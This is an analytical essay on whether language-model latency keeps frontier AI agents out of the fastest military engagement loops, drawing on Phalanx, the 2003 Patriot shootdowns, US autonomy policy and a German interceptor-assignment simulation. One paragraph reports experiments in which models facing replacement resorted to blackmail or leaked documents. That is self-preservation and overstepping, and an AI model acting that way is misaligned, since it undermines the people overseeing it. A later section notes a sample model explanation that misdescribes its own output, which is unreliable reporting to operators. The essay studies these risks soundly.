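# Does Inference Latency Keep Frontier Language-Model Agents Out of the Fastest Military Decision Loops?

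## What the claim says and where a language model's time goes

Military uses of artificial intelligence run at widely different speeds, and the oldest are among the fastest. Since the early 1980s, about 40 militaries have deployed weapons that can fire on incoming threats by algorithm, Michael Horowitz says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons. That policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A familiar example is the Phalanx gun on warships, which runs on a narrow automated system, meaning software built for one task that uses fixed rules or a specialised trained model.

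A frontier language-model agent is one of the most capable general-purpose language models, run so that it plans, uses tools and acts over several steps. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* contrasts narrow systems, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and keep changing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US targeting platform Maven Smart System relied mainly on computer vision for years and has recently added frontier models.

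Many people infer from the speed of the two kinds of system where each will end up. The inference runs roughly like this:

1. Some engagements allow only seconds for a decision.
2. A frontier agent that reasons before it answers takes longer than that.
3. So the fastest engagements will stay with narrow automated systems, and the agents will do slower work, such as planning strikes on newly found targets.

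The claim concerns physical and electronic engagements, which involve missiles, drones, guns, radars and jammers. It leaves out network attack and defence because language-model agents already count among the fast actors there. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took 1.5 to 3 seconds per decision, or 20 to 40 decisions a minute, in an automated penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a network). These response times were observed in one set-up, not in a controlled benchmark, but a person typing each attempt by hand would struggle to keep up. On the defending side, *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a configuration in which a language model both plans the defence and picks each tactical action, which the study's baseline leaves to a specially trained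 policy. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, made the same exception for cyberspace in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He expects machines to take over much sooner there, partly because software is their native environment.

### How much time different decisions allow

The argument's first statement is true, but "seconds" covers a very wide range of times. An engagement loop is the cycle of detecting, tracking, deciding on and firing at a threat already present. It usually lasts seconds or less, and in electronic warfare it can be far shorter.

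In signal jamming, a radar sends out pulses and listens for echoes, and a jammer tries to drown out the echoes or fake them. In a worked example from the instrument maker Teledyne LeCroy, the pulses are about 510 microseconds apart, or roughly half a millisecond. Some radars change frequency from one pulse to the next. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* explains that this forces the jammer either to spread its power thinly or to track every change. A jammer that tracks every change has less time per decision than a language model needs to write one word.

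Jamming also involves a slower decision. When an enemy radar behaves in a way that the jammer's software does not recognise, the jammer needs a new response. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* sets a requirement of seconds to minutes for this reprogramming in US Air Force systems facing the most advanced threats. Systems that reprogram themselves are known as cognitive electronic warfare systems. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Karen Zita Haigh, a specialist in the field, says they must learn from their own actions at "mission-relevant time scales" with minimal human supervision. The latency argument is therefore doubtful for this decision, even though it holds for the faster one in jamming.

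People usually have missile interception in mind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* reports that protection systems on armoured vehicles, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, defeat rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles in milliseconds, while defences against rockets and mortar shells intercept within seconds of radar detection. It also reports that in the 2003 Iraq war, the operator of a Patriot missile battery had less than ten seconds between detection of a target and impact. The target was a friendly Tornado aircraft. Scharre calls this class of defence a "very narrow domain" of machine control, and it has existed for decades without language models.

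Drone defence allows somewhat longer, at least against one drone. A small drone flying at 30 metres per second, first detected a kilometre away, arrives in about 33 seconds. If ten arrive together and the defender handles them one at a time, there are about three seconds for each. Detection range matters as much as decision speed, because halving the distance at which a sensor picks up the drone halves the time for everything that follows.

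Dynamic targeting means finding, choosing and striking targets that were not in the day's plan. It usually takes minutes to hours. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, told CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the turnaround to the next strike in the Iran campaign was potentially under four hours. The US Army wants to get information from a satellite image to an artillery battery faster. Scharre says this now takes hours and might fall to minutes. Parts of the work may get faster still. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on software meant to produce such options that quickly. The strike itself would still take longer, because people must check the target and a weapon must reach it.

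The daily air plan, which US and allied staffs call the air tasking order, is slower still. It assigns aircraft to missions over a 24-hour period, and staff typically start on it about three days ahead. That lead time is about half a billion times longer than the interval between radar pulses.

### Where the seconds go

The second statement in the argument depends on inference latency, the time from giving a model its input to having a usable answer. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. It reads much faster than it writes because it can process the tokens of a prompt largely in parallel but must write its output one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so 900 tokens of output take about 900 passes through the model's network, and each pass must finish before the next can start.

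Many of those tokens never appear in the answer. Frontier models do better on hard problems when they first generate reasoning tokens, text in which the model works through the problem, and each of these costs as much time as a token of the answer. The whole delay for one step of an agent's work is then

**latency = link delay + time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ tokens per second + tool calls**

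Link delay is the time data spends travelling to the model and back. It is longer when the model runs in the cloud (a remote data centre) than at the edge (a computer aboard the weapon or vehicle). CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* describes minimising this delay as one advantage of running a model locally. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. It includes any queue at the data centre and the time spent reading the prompt, so it grows with the prompt's length. Some services measure it to the first visible token, which comes after the reasoning, so adding the time for reasoning tokens to their figures would count it twice. Tool calls are pauses while other software runs, such as a database search or a radar calculation.

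Suppose a model writes 900 tokens, most of them reasoning, at 60 tokens per second after a one-second wait. The writing takes 15 seconds and the whole step takes 16, not counting time spent on the link or tools. An agent that needs ten such steps, one after another, takes 160 seconds.

By the same arithmetic, doubling the writing speed would cut the step from 16 seconds to 8.5. Cutting the output to a 30-token answer with no reasoning would bring it to 1.5 seconds on the original hardware. Dropping the reasoning is the easiest way to save time, but it removes much of what made a frontier model attractive for the job. Faster writing alone cannot take the step below one second, because the initial wait remains.

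A narrow trained model avoids most of this because it doesn't generate text. *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares both kinds of model on the same driving decisions. A small neural network trained for the task took about 1.2 to 1.5 milliseconds per decision, while a language model took up to 1.26 seconds, about nine hundred times as long. That language model had only a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

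Electronic warfare is a military example of the same problem. In *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar*, Ahmad, Zaman and colleagues (2026) built an agent around a nine-billion-parameter model on a desktop workstation. It takes a plain-language command, chooses a signal-processing method for a simulated radar and runs it. Handling a single jammer took 10.14 seconds, including 0.36 seconds of signal processing. The slowest of the four timed tasks took 13.45 seconds. Better hardware would presumably cut these times, but even a small model running on site, with no link delay, was too slow for any part of jamming except the part that happens over seconds to minutes.

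At 60 tokens per second, a model takes about 17 milliseconds to generate one token. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the think tank CSIS, describes warfare in which AI agents operate "in milliseconds". That description fits narrow systems, or perhaps the individual operations inside an agent, much better than it fits an agent that reasons.

A slow answer does harm mainly when the world changes while the model is thinking. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a latency-sensitive task as one in which an agent observes the world at time *t*, thinks for a period Δ, and earns a score that depends on its action and on the state of the world at *t* + Δ. In ordinary tasks, such as writing code, the score depends on the action and the information the agent had. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 4.8 kilometres during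 a 16-second step, so an order computed for its old position may be worthless. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) calls this gap between observation and action "action age". The quality of the decision still matters in latency-sensitive tasks. In a trading simulation by Kang and colleagues, smaller models answered sooner but often missed complex patterns in the market, and their bad decisions cancelled the advantage.

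Setting the worked example against the time windows gives a first test of the argument.

| Decision | Time available | One step (16 seconds) | Ten steps (160 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a radar from pulse to pulse | About 0.0005 seconds | About 30,000 times too slow | Far too slow |
| Intercepting a missile or shell | Milliseconds to about ten seconds | Too slow | Too slow |
| Stopping one small drone | About half a minute | Fits, using half the time | Too slow |
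| Answering an unfamiliar radar | Seconds to minutes | Often fits | Fits only at the slow end |
| Dynamic targeting | Minutes to hours | Fits | Usually fits |
| Daily air plan | A day or more | Fits | Fits |

On these numbers, the argument's two premises hold up well for missiles and pulse-by-pulse jamming. For drones and unfamiliar radars, whether they hold depends on how many steps the agent takes.

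### What the conclusion also needs

Even so, the conclusion follows from the numbers only if latency is the binding constraint, meaning that armed forces would put these models into the fastest loops if the models were quicker. Horowitz gave Schneider other reasons for their absence. He thinks large language models are not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons, and he points out that nobody has settled how to test them for uses in which failure kills people. He also argues that an autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so a model that runs only in the cloud cannot power one. Even if engineers fitted a large language model aboard the weapon, he doubts that it would pass the Pentagon's review. A tenfold gain in speed would not solve the reliability and testing problems, so if Horowitz is right, latency may not be what keeps the models out, even if they are slow.

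The argument also depends on latency staying high, but there are several ways to reduce it. One is to compute with less precise numbers. Kang and colleagues report that going from 16 bits to 8 can halve latency with almost no loss of quality, while going to 4 can cut it to a quarter but often damages the model badly. Another is distillation, which trains a smaller or faster model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. *A Communication-Centric 6G-LLM Architecture for Scalable Tactical Autonomous Defense Vehicle Networks* (2026) assigns a distilled seven-billion-parameter model a nominal delay of 15 milliseconds and finds that a fleet of military vehicles stays well inside a 100-millisecond limit. But the commands are short, typically under 128 tokens, and 15 milliseconds is only about enough time for the model in the worked example to write one token. A system that fast can pick an option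 from a list but has no time to reason in text, and it is doubtful that it still counts as a frontier agent.

A language model can influence a fast decision loop from outside it, and the assumption that it can't is the one most likely to mislead. Civilian engineers already split control by speed. According to *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026), a promising design for mobile phone networks has language models set policies on timescales above one second and leaves everything faster to lightweight controllers. The language model therefore sets the goals of the fast loop without running in it.

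The radar agent of Ahmad and colleagues works in much the same way. The model takes ten seconds to choose a method and its settings, and that method then suppresses the jammer, so a bad choice directly affects the signal. The agent succeeded end to end in 86% of 180 trials, compared with 15% for a simple keyword-matching controller. In eight of the trials, though, the model correctly stated the condition a method requires, then used the method where that condition did not hold. Faster inference would not have prevented those errors.

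In targeting, a language-model agent can influence a fast system through the inputs it supplies. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes agents that read sensor feeds, radio transcripts and intelligence reports together and can direct sensors. In one example, a sector is recorded as low-threat until an agent connects new radar data with a pattern that preceded an earlier ambush and raises the threat level. An automated defence that takes its threat levels from such an agent would fire within seconds on a judgement the language model had reached minutes earlier.

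This is also why the question matters for AI safety. In Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments, models with access to a fictional company's email resorted to blackmail or leaked documents when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, often after reasoning in writing about doing so. Scharre warns armed forces in a CNAS essay (2026) that general-purpose models can fail in new ways and are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. A narrow interceptor can fail terribly, as the Patriot did, but it does not deliberate about its orders. If deliberating models stay in planning and targeting, the experimental findings bear most directly on the choice of targets. Misbehaviour by those models could then affect the last seconds of missile defence only through the instructions and data they pass down. The findings may apply more widely if developers distil such models into fast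 ones, but the experiments did not test whether a fast copy inherits the misbehaviour.

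## Ship and base defence: Phalanx and other systems that fire within seconds

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. It is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past all the others. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it is the only deployed gun of its class that can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and check for a kill, by itself.

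### From detection to firing

Phalanx uses two radar antennas and a computer. The first antenna searches for objects near the ship and supplies the bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude of each. The computer then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it is heading for the ship or could still turn and hit it, and whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum. If the object meets these criteria, the mount swings towards it, and at about 8 kilometres the second, more precise antenna takes over the tracking. At about 2 kilometres the system either opens fire or recommends firing to the operator, depending on the mode. The gun fires 75 rounds a second, which empties a full magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds. The radar tracks both the rounds and the target, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst.

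People make most of their decisions before the automatic engagement starts. The crew choose the mode and can adjust the speed limits. Horowitz told Schneider that an operator can switch on the algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. The operator can still halt the gun after that, but has only seconds to notice a problem.

The software's speed can be irrelevant if the crew chooses the wrong mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby because nobody expected an attack.

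The land version of Phalanx, part of a system called C-RAM, protects bases against rockets, artillery and mortars. The US Army's chief of staff asked for it in 2004 to defend troops in Iraq. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* explains that C-RAM connects the gun to separate radars, which detect an incoming round and work out where it came from. The system then turns on strobe lights so that people take cover, authorises the gun to fire, and sends an armed drone after whoever launched the round. The gun has to fire within seconds, but the drone must first reach the launch site and find the attackers, which is closer to dynamic targeting and might leave time to use a language model.

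Aegis, the radar and missile system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, has an automatic mode that does a similar job at much longer range. The crew write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, about a track's speed, altitude, heading, identity and other features. In the most automatic setting, Aegis launches interceptors at any track that matches the rules unless the crew stop it. It can take more context into account than Phalanx, but people have to put that context into the rules beforehand.

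### How far a missile travels during a decision

The horizon hides a missile flying 3 metres above the sea from a radar mounted 20 metres up until the missile is roughly 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 83 seconds, and one travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers it in 25 seconds.

Phalanx has much less time than that. The slower missile takes 27 seconds to reach the ship from the 8-kilometre handover, and the faster one takes 8 seconds. From 2 kilometres, where the gun opens fire, they take about 7 and 2 seconds respectively.

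The table shows how far each missile travels while a system decides. Sixteen seconds is the time for the reasoning step worked out earlier, 2 seconds represents a short answer without reasoning, and 0.3 seconds a faster model that only picks from a list.

| Time to decide | Distance at 300 m/s | Distance at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 4.8 km | 16 km |
| 2 seconds | 600 m | 2 km |
| 0.3 seconds | 90 m | 300 m |

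Detecting a missile at long range leaves more time for a language model than people usually assume. If a ship detects the slower missile at 25 kilometres and a model reasons for 16 seconds, the missile is still 20 kilometres away and the crew have 67 seconds left. With the faster missile, the same step leaves 9 kilometres and 9 seconds. That is too little time for a second reasoning step, and probably too little for any defence except the gun and other short-range systems.

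Inside the gun's range, a model has no time to reason. The faster missile covers the last 2 kilometres in about 2 seconds, so a 2-second answer would come too late. A 0.3-second answer might be fast enough for a single decision to fire, but aiming requires a stream of corrections. The rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres per second. If they kept that speed, the first would meet the faster missile after about one second, some 1,050 metres from the ship, leaving the computer about one more second to correct its aim.

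A late hit can also fail to protect the ship. In a 1983 exercise, a Phalanx on USS Antrim hit a target drone at close range. Debris bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

Designers can therefore divide the work according to the time available. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) at the Naval Postgraduate School gave each step of an air defence engagement a share of the time that the incoming threat allowed. Their four simulated scenarios ranged from low stress, where people decide, to high stress, where decisions are fully automated, with AI assistance in the two between. On the figures above, a language model could plausibly assist in the middle of that range, but latency keeps it out of the last few seconds.

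### Why a faster language model would not simply replace the gun's software

Even if a frontier model could answer in a millisecond, Phalanx would be hard to improve on for the job it does. Its computer nearly always has to work out whether an object will hit the ship, and it needs only a handful of measurements, all from its own radar. General knowledge adds little to that calculation.

Phalanx is also self-contained. It needs electrical power and cooling water but little else from the ship, so it can keep working when other parts of the ship are damaged. A language model in a remote data centre would be unavailable if the ship lost its communications link. Running a large model aboard would take far more computing hardware than Phalanx uses, and that hardware would be exposed to enemy attack.

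Horowitz describes the software in such weapons as essentially deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same output. Engineers can replay a recorded approach, change one number and see where the decision changes. The Navy spent years testing Phalanx. It tried a prototype at sea in 1973, found that performance and reliability needed more work, and approved production only in 1978, after a second ship had completed operational tests. Engineers can also make a language model's output repeatable by fixing its settings, but a small change in the wording of its input may still change the answer unpredictably, so testers would have to cover many more inputs.

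Army officials have also described language models' limited abilities as an obstacle. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* reported in October 2025 that the models could not yet do the spatial reasoning or real-time tracking of events needed to give a soldier a plan. That judgement is more than a year old and may no longer hold because models have improved so much, but the article is still useful evidence of what the Army wanted. Major General Frank Lozano, who headed the Army's missile programmes, wanted AI-enabled fire control that could engage targets very quickly with few people. He was waiting for the technology to mature, and the article did not mention response times.

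Narrow systems can still be unsafe. Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft answers a coded query to show that it is friendly. In 1991, a Phalanx in automatic mode on USS Jarrett locked onto chaff (radar-reflecting strips) that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a US aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered firing too early. The software is predictable, but its response may be wrong when the scene contains something that its tests leave out.

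### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Department of Defense Directive (DoDD) 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on these weapons. The definition of an autonomous weapon system given earlier comes from this directive and includes operator-supervised systems, which let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

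Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on how people use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to run autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine. But a system designed to run in both modes counts as autonomous under the directive, whichever mode the crew select.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts several classes, including operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more threats at once than the defence can handle one by one. This exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones, not people. Phalanx and C-RAM fit this description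 closely when an operator supervises them.

The exemption from senior review depends on how forces intend to use a weapon, and the directive has no separate rule for language models. Horowitz doubts that a weapon built on a language model would pass the Pentagon's review, but the text appears to exempt a supervised gun that uses one from the senior review if the gun only defends a ship against missiles. The fastest defensive loops are therefore among the uses with the lightest formal approval process.

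The testing requirements would still apply, because even exempt systems must go through realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. Later changes to the software need further testing. The directive also refers to a state transition matrix, a table of how a system can move from one operating state to another, and changes to that table may require new tests of the whole weapon. Engineers can write such a table for a gun with a few modes, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a language model, whose behaviour can shift with anything in its prompt. The same question would arise with each new version of the model.

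These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

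Practice may also fall short of the written standard. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The survey suggests that testing is a less certain barrier than the directive alone implies, but it does not establish that weapons testing under the directive is weak, because the sample is small and the principles are only guidance.

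### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The best argument for putting a reasoning model into a fast defence system comes from the Patriot, a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine were successful against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. On 22 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the two men aboard. The other friendly-fire engagement killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

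The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's speed didn't help, because the classification was wrong and the crew acted on it. Someone who knew which aircraft were in the air that night might have doubted the classification.

The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that Britain's inquiry had found several causes, including the failure of the Tornado's IFF, the Patriot software's wide criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* adds crew training, firing doctrine and "autonomous Patriot battery operation". "Autonomous" here means that the battery was cut off from the wider network because, according to FlightGlobal, vital parts of its communications equipment were still on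 their way to the Gulf.

The US investigation was less critical of the crew, concluding that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible because a crew can correctly follow procedures that are themselves flawed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, went further in January 2005. It said the Patriots had too much autonomy and their operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. A larger role for operators helps only if they have the time and knowledge to question the system's choices. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late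 1970s, wrote in a 2017 CNAS report that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

By the account given earlier, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, so a reasoning model that took 16 seconds would have answered too late to catch the error. An account in the AI Incident Database, however, puts the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when the battery's missile hit it. At that distance, the crew could have waited 16 seconds for an answer and still had time to act, if they had known that they were looking at an aircraft. An incoming missile at 1,000 metres per second would have covered the 16 miles in about 26 seconds, and waiting would have used up more than half of that time. How long the crew could safely wait therefore depended on whether the object was an aircraft or a missile, which was what they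 needed to find out.

The model would have needed the right information as well as enough time. The table lists what might have saved the Tornado.

| Missing context | When people could have supplied it | Would a model have had it at the moment of firing? |
|---|---|---|
| No Iraqi aircraft were flying, so such a missile was unlikely | Before the shift, with updates | Only if someone had already entered it |
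| The codes for Mode 1, a basic IFF signal | Before the shift | No, because the battery could not read the signal |
| Data from other radars and headquarters | Once the communications equipment arrived | No |
| The Tornado's planned return to base | Hours earlier, from the air plan | Only if the plan had reached the battery |

The first two rows come from SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, so the battery could have recognised the Tornado if someone had loaded the codes. The inquiry also faulted the missile criteria for being generic, with no data specific to Iraq. Both problems existed well before the Tornado appeared, and an officer with a checklist could have found them. A language model reviewing the battery's settings that afternoon might also have found them, and its latency would not have mattered.

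A language model could still help at the moment of firing. Nobody can write a rule for every combination of failures, and the fault in the Tornado's IFF had gone undetected. The aircraft was also the second of a pair. If the battery's radar had been tracking the first, a model might have inferred that the supposed missile was following another aircraft down towards a friendly airfield. Rules based on a short list of criteria tend not to capture this kind of inference. A model that could make it within a few seconds would be valuable against aircraft, but it would have to be very reliable, because a mistaken order to hold fire could lead to the loss of the battery and its crew.

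The settings are the better place to intervene for the errors that the inquiries documented. A mistake in the settings is also more dangerous than a single bad decision, because it affects every track until someone notices. The generic missile criteria of 2003 were a mistake of this kind, made by people. A language model that helped write such criteria would need testing as strict as that of the weapon's own software, even if the model took hours to answer.

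## A German experiment that let a language model assign interceptors

When several missiles arrive together, a defence has to decide which interceptor to send after which missile. It can make that decision minutes before impact, so it has more time than it would for firing a gun. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), two engineers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gave the decision to a language model in a simulation. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* describes how GPT-4o mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, matched ten interceptors to ten incoming targets that threatened three defended sites.

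### The assignment problem

Military researchers call this the weapon–target assignment problem. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten interceptors with ten targets one to one, and ten billion if several interceptors can chase the same target.

The problem is easy if the pairings do not affect each other. Each possible pairing then has a fixed value, such as the time the interceptor needs to reach the target, and the total is the sum of these values. The Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, always finds the set of pairings with the lowest total. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of weapons, so an ordinary computer can solve a ten-against-ten case in well under a millisecond.

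The problem gets harder when several weapons may share a target. Suppose a target is worth 10 points and each interceptor has a 60% chance of destroying it. Sending one interceptor cuts the expected surviving value from 10 to 4, and sending a second cuts it from 4 to 1.6. The second interceptor is worth only 2.4 points, compared with 6 for the first, so an interceptor's value depends on where the others are going. This version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

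Engineers settle for good approximations, for example by repeatedly making whichever assignment adds the most value. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adapts that approach to units that know only their own weapons and want to transmit as little as possible, because radio signals can reveal their positions.

### What the model did and what it left to other software

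At each decision, the DLR simulation sent GPT-4o mini a text listing the distance and closing speed for every interceptor-target pair, each target's threat level and time to reach its site, each site's priority, and the current assignment. The model returned ten numbers, which gave the target for each interceptor. Conventional guidance then steered the interceptors until the next decision.

The experiment was designed to eliminate hand-tuned weights. A conventional solver needs someone to decide in advance how much extra distance to accept to stop a more dangerous target. Autenrieb and Ostermann regard such weights as brittle because a setting that suits one attack may not suit another. They gave the model the same measurements with general instructions, such as to prefer short distances and protect high-priority sites.

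Other software checked each reply. If the format was wrong, it prompted the model again, and after repeated errors or a timeout it used a conventional solver instead. It also changed any out-of-range target number to one within the valid range, which is risky because it can turn an obvious error into a valid order to attack a target the model did not specify.

A timeout of this kind has to run outside the model, because language models are bad at keeping time. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes tests in which language models commanded small drones. The timing came within two seconds of the requested ten seconds in only a quarter of 110 simulated trials, so the system leaves every task with a deadline to lower-level software. DLR's fallback follows the same principle, but a deployed version would still need the conventional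 solver. The DLR paper does not report how often the fallback ran.

### Whether one to two seconds is fast enough

The model typically replied in 1–2 seconds. Autenrieb and Ostermann say that assignment loops usually update at about 0.5–1 Hz, or once every one to two seconds, and conclude that the model is compatible with them. It is barely compatible, because a two-second reply is too slow for a loop that updates every second. But a two-second delay is less than 1% of the simulated engagement, which lasted 290 seconds.

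The reply times are close to the 1.5 seconds calculated earlier for a short answer, because these replies were short too. Autenrieb and Ostermann call their method reasoning-based, but they prompted the model to return only the row of numbers, so it wrote no reasoning tokens. GPT-4o mini was not a frontier model, even in 2024. The experiment is therefore evidence about a small model doing a narrow task, and a frontier agent that reasons for 16 seconds would be far too slow for the update rate.

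The paper does not state whether the simulated missiles kept moving while the model generated its reply. Its pseudocode collects data at the start of an interval, calls the model, and then applies the answer to the whole interval, which suggests that the simulation paused during the call. If it did, the delay did not affect the defenders, and the successful result is weak evidence of how they would perform in real time.

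A live clock might have made little difference here, because the targets did not manoeuvre. An assignment that was right two seconds ago is usually still right if every target is flying straight.

A related DLR simulation suggests what manoeuvring would change. In *Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance*, Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz (2025) ran the Hungarian algorithm once a second, without a language model. In one scenario, a target began turning at 40 seconds. The algorithm swapped the targets of two interceptors at 44 seconds and made another swap at 47 seconds.

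A model that took two seconds would have made each swap two seconds late. At their launch speed of 400 metres per second, the interceptors would each have flown 800 metres towards the wrong target, a modest error in an engagement that starts at a range of about 100 kilometres. A model that reasoned for 16 seconds about the situation at 44 seconds would have answered at 60 seconds, and by then its answer would have been out of date for 13 seconds. Latency can therefore rule out a slow reasoning model at this layer, but it is a much weaker objection to a small model.

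A recent Pentagon request is another indication of how much delay buyers will accept. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that turns incoming sensor data into displayed results within five seconds, and preferably within two, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The comparison is rough because the software would identify and track threats, not assign weapons to them.

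### What the model added

All ten interceptors hit their targets before any site was lost. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that the conventional algorithms achieved similar results, but they give no table of interception times, reassignments or failures. They tested one scenario, with equal numbers on both sides, all interceptors already in the air, and a central coordinator that knew every position. If several methods can all succeed at a task this easy, similar results do not show which is better. The paper has no measurements to support the claim in its abstract that the model improved consistency and adaptability.

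The model's contribution is also unclear. The opening assignment came from either the Hungarian algorithm, which the pseudocode shows, or a random draw. The model was then prompted to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the opening assignment was good, a program that copied it each time might have done as well.

Autenrieb and Ostermann cite the assignment at time zero as evidence of the model's spatial reasoning, although by their own description the model had not yet made a decision. The experiment therefore does little to answer the doubts about spatial reasoning that Defense One reported a month earlier.

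The paper also prints an illustrative reply. According to its explanation, interceptors 4 and 8 have been reassigned, but the row of numbers is identical to the previous assignment. The stated purpose is to reduce the time that the most important threat needs to reach its site, which is the opposite of what a defender wants. The caption presents this as a potential response, so it may not be real output. Still, the paper counts interpretability among the method's main benefits, and an operator with only seconds to decide might read the explanation without checking the numbers. Software could catch the false reassignment claim by comparing the two rows, but checking the stated reasons would be much harder.

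The conventional solver is a strong competitor to the language model. In the tests by Ostermann and colleagues, it handled turning targets, a missile launched partway through the engagement, and attackers who outnumbered the interceptors. A laptop simulated each whole scenario in about ten seconds, enough time for five to ten replies from GPT-4o mini. Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz (2026), in *Towards Cooperative Guidance in Air-Defense*, chose the solver partly because it is deterministic. A method that gave inconsistent answers could make interceptors keep swapping targets and waste their energy.

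The solver can account only for the factors in its objective function, and the DLR team still tunes their weights by hand. If a radio message reported that one of the three sites had been evacuated, the Hungarian algorithm could not interpret it. A language model could, and might lower that site's priority before the solver next ran. This seems a more promising use for the model than choosing the pairings itself, and it would allow a longer delay. The DLR experiment did not test this use, because all the model's inputs were numbers that a solver could also use.

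A US Air Force exercise in 2025 suggests that context of this kind is hard to get right. Teams built AI tools that matched weapons to targets for strikes, a slower job than air defence. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But the software lacked some of the knowledge it needed, so some of its options were not viable. For example, some relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The article does not say whether the tools used language models.

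### Later studies

Other researchers have since given language models similar jobs. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and two colleagues used GPT and DeepSeek models to allocate tasks within a swarm. Two of the four researchers are from a Chinese aircraft design institute in Chengdu. Outside air defence, *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports an average of 3 seconds for reasoning about a robot swarm's tasks and 0.6 seconds for assigning the subtasks.

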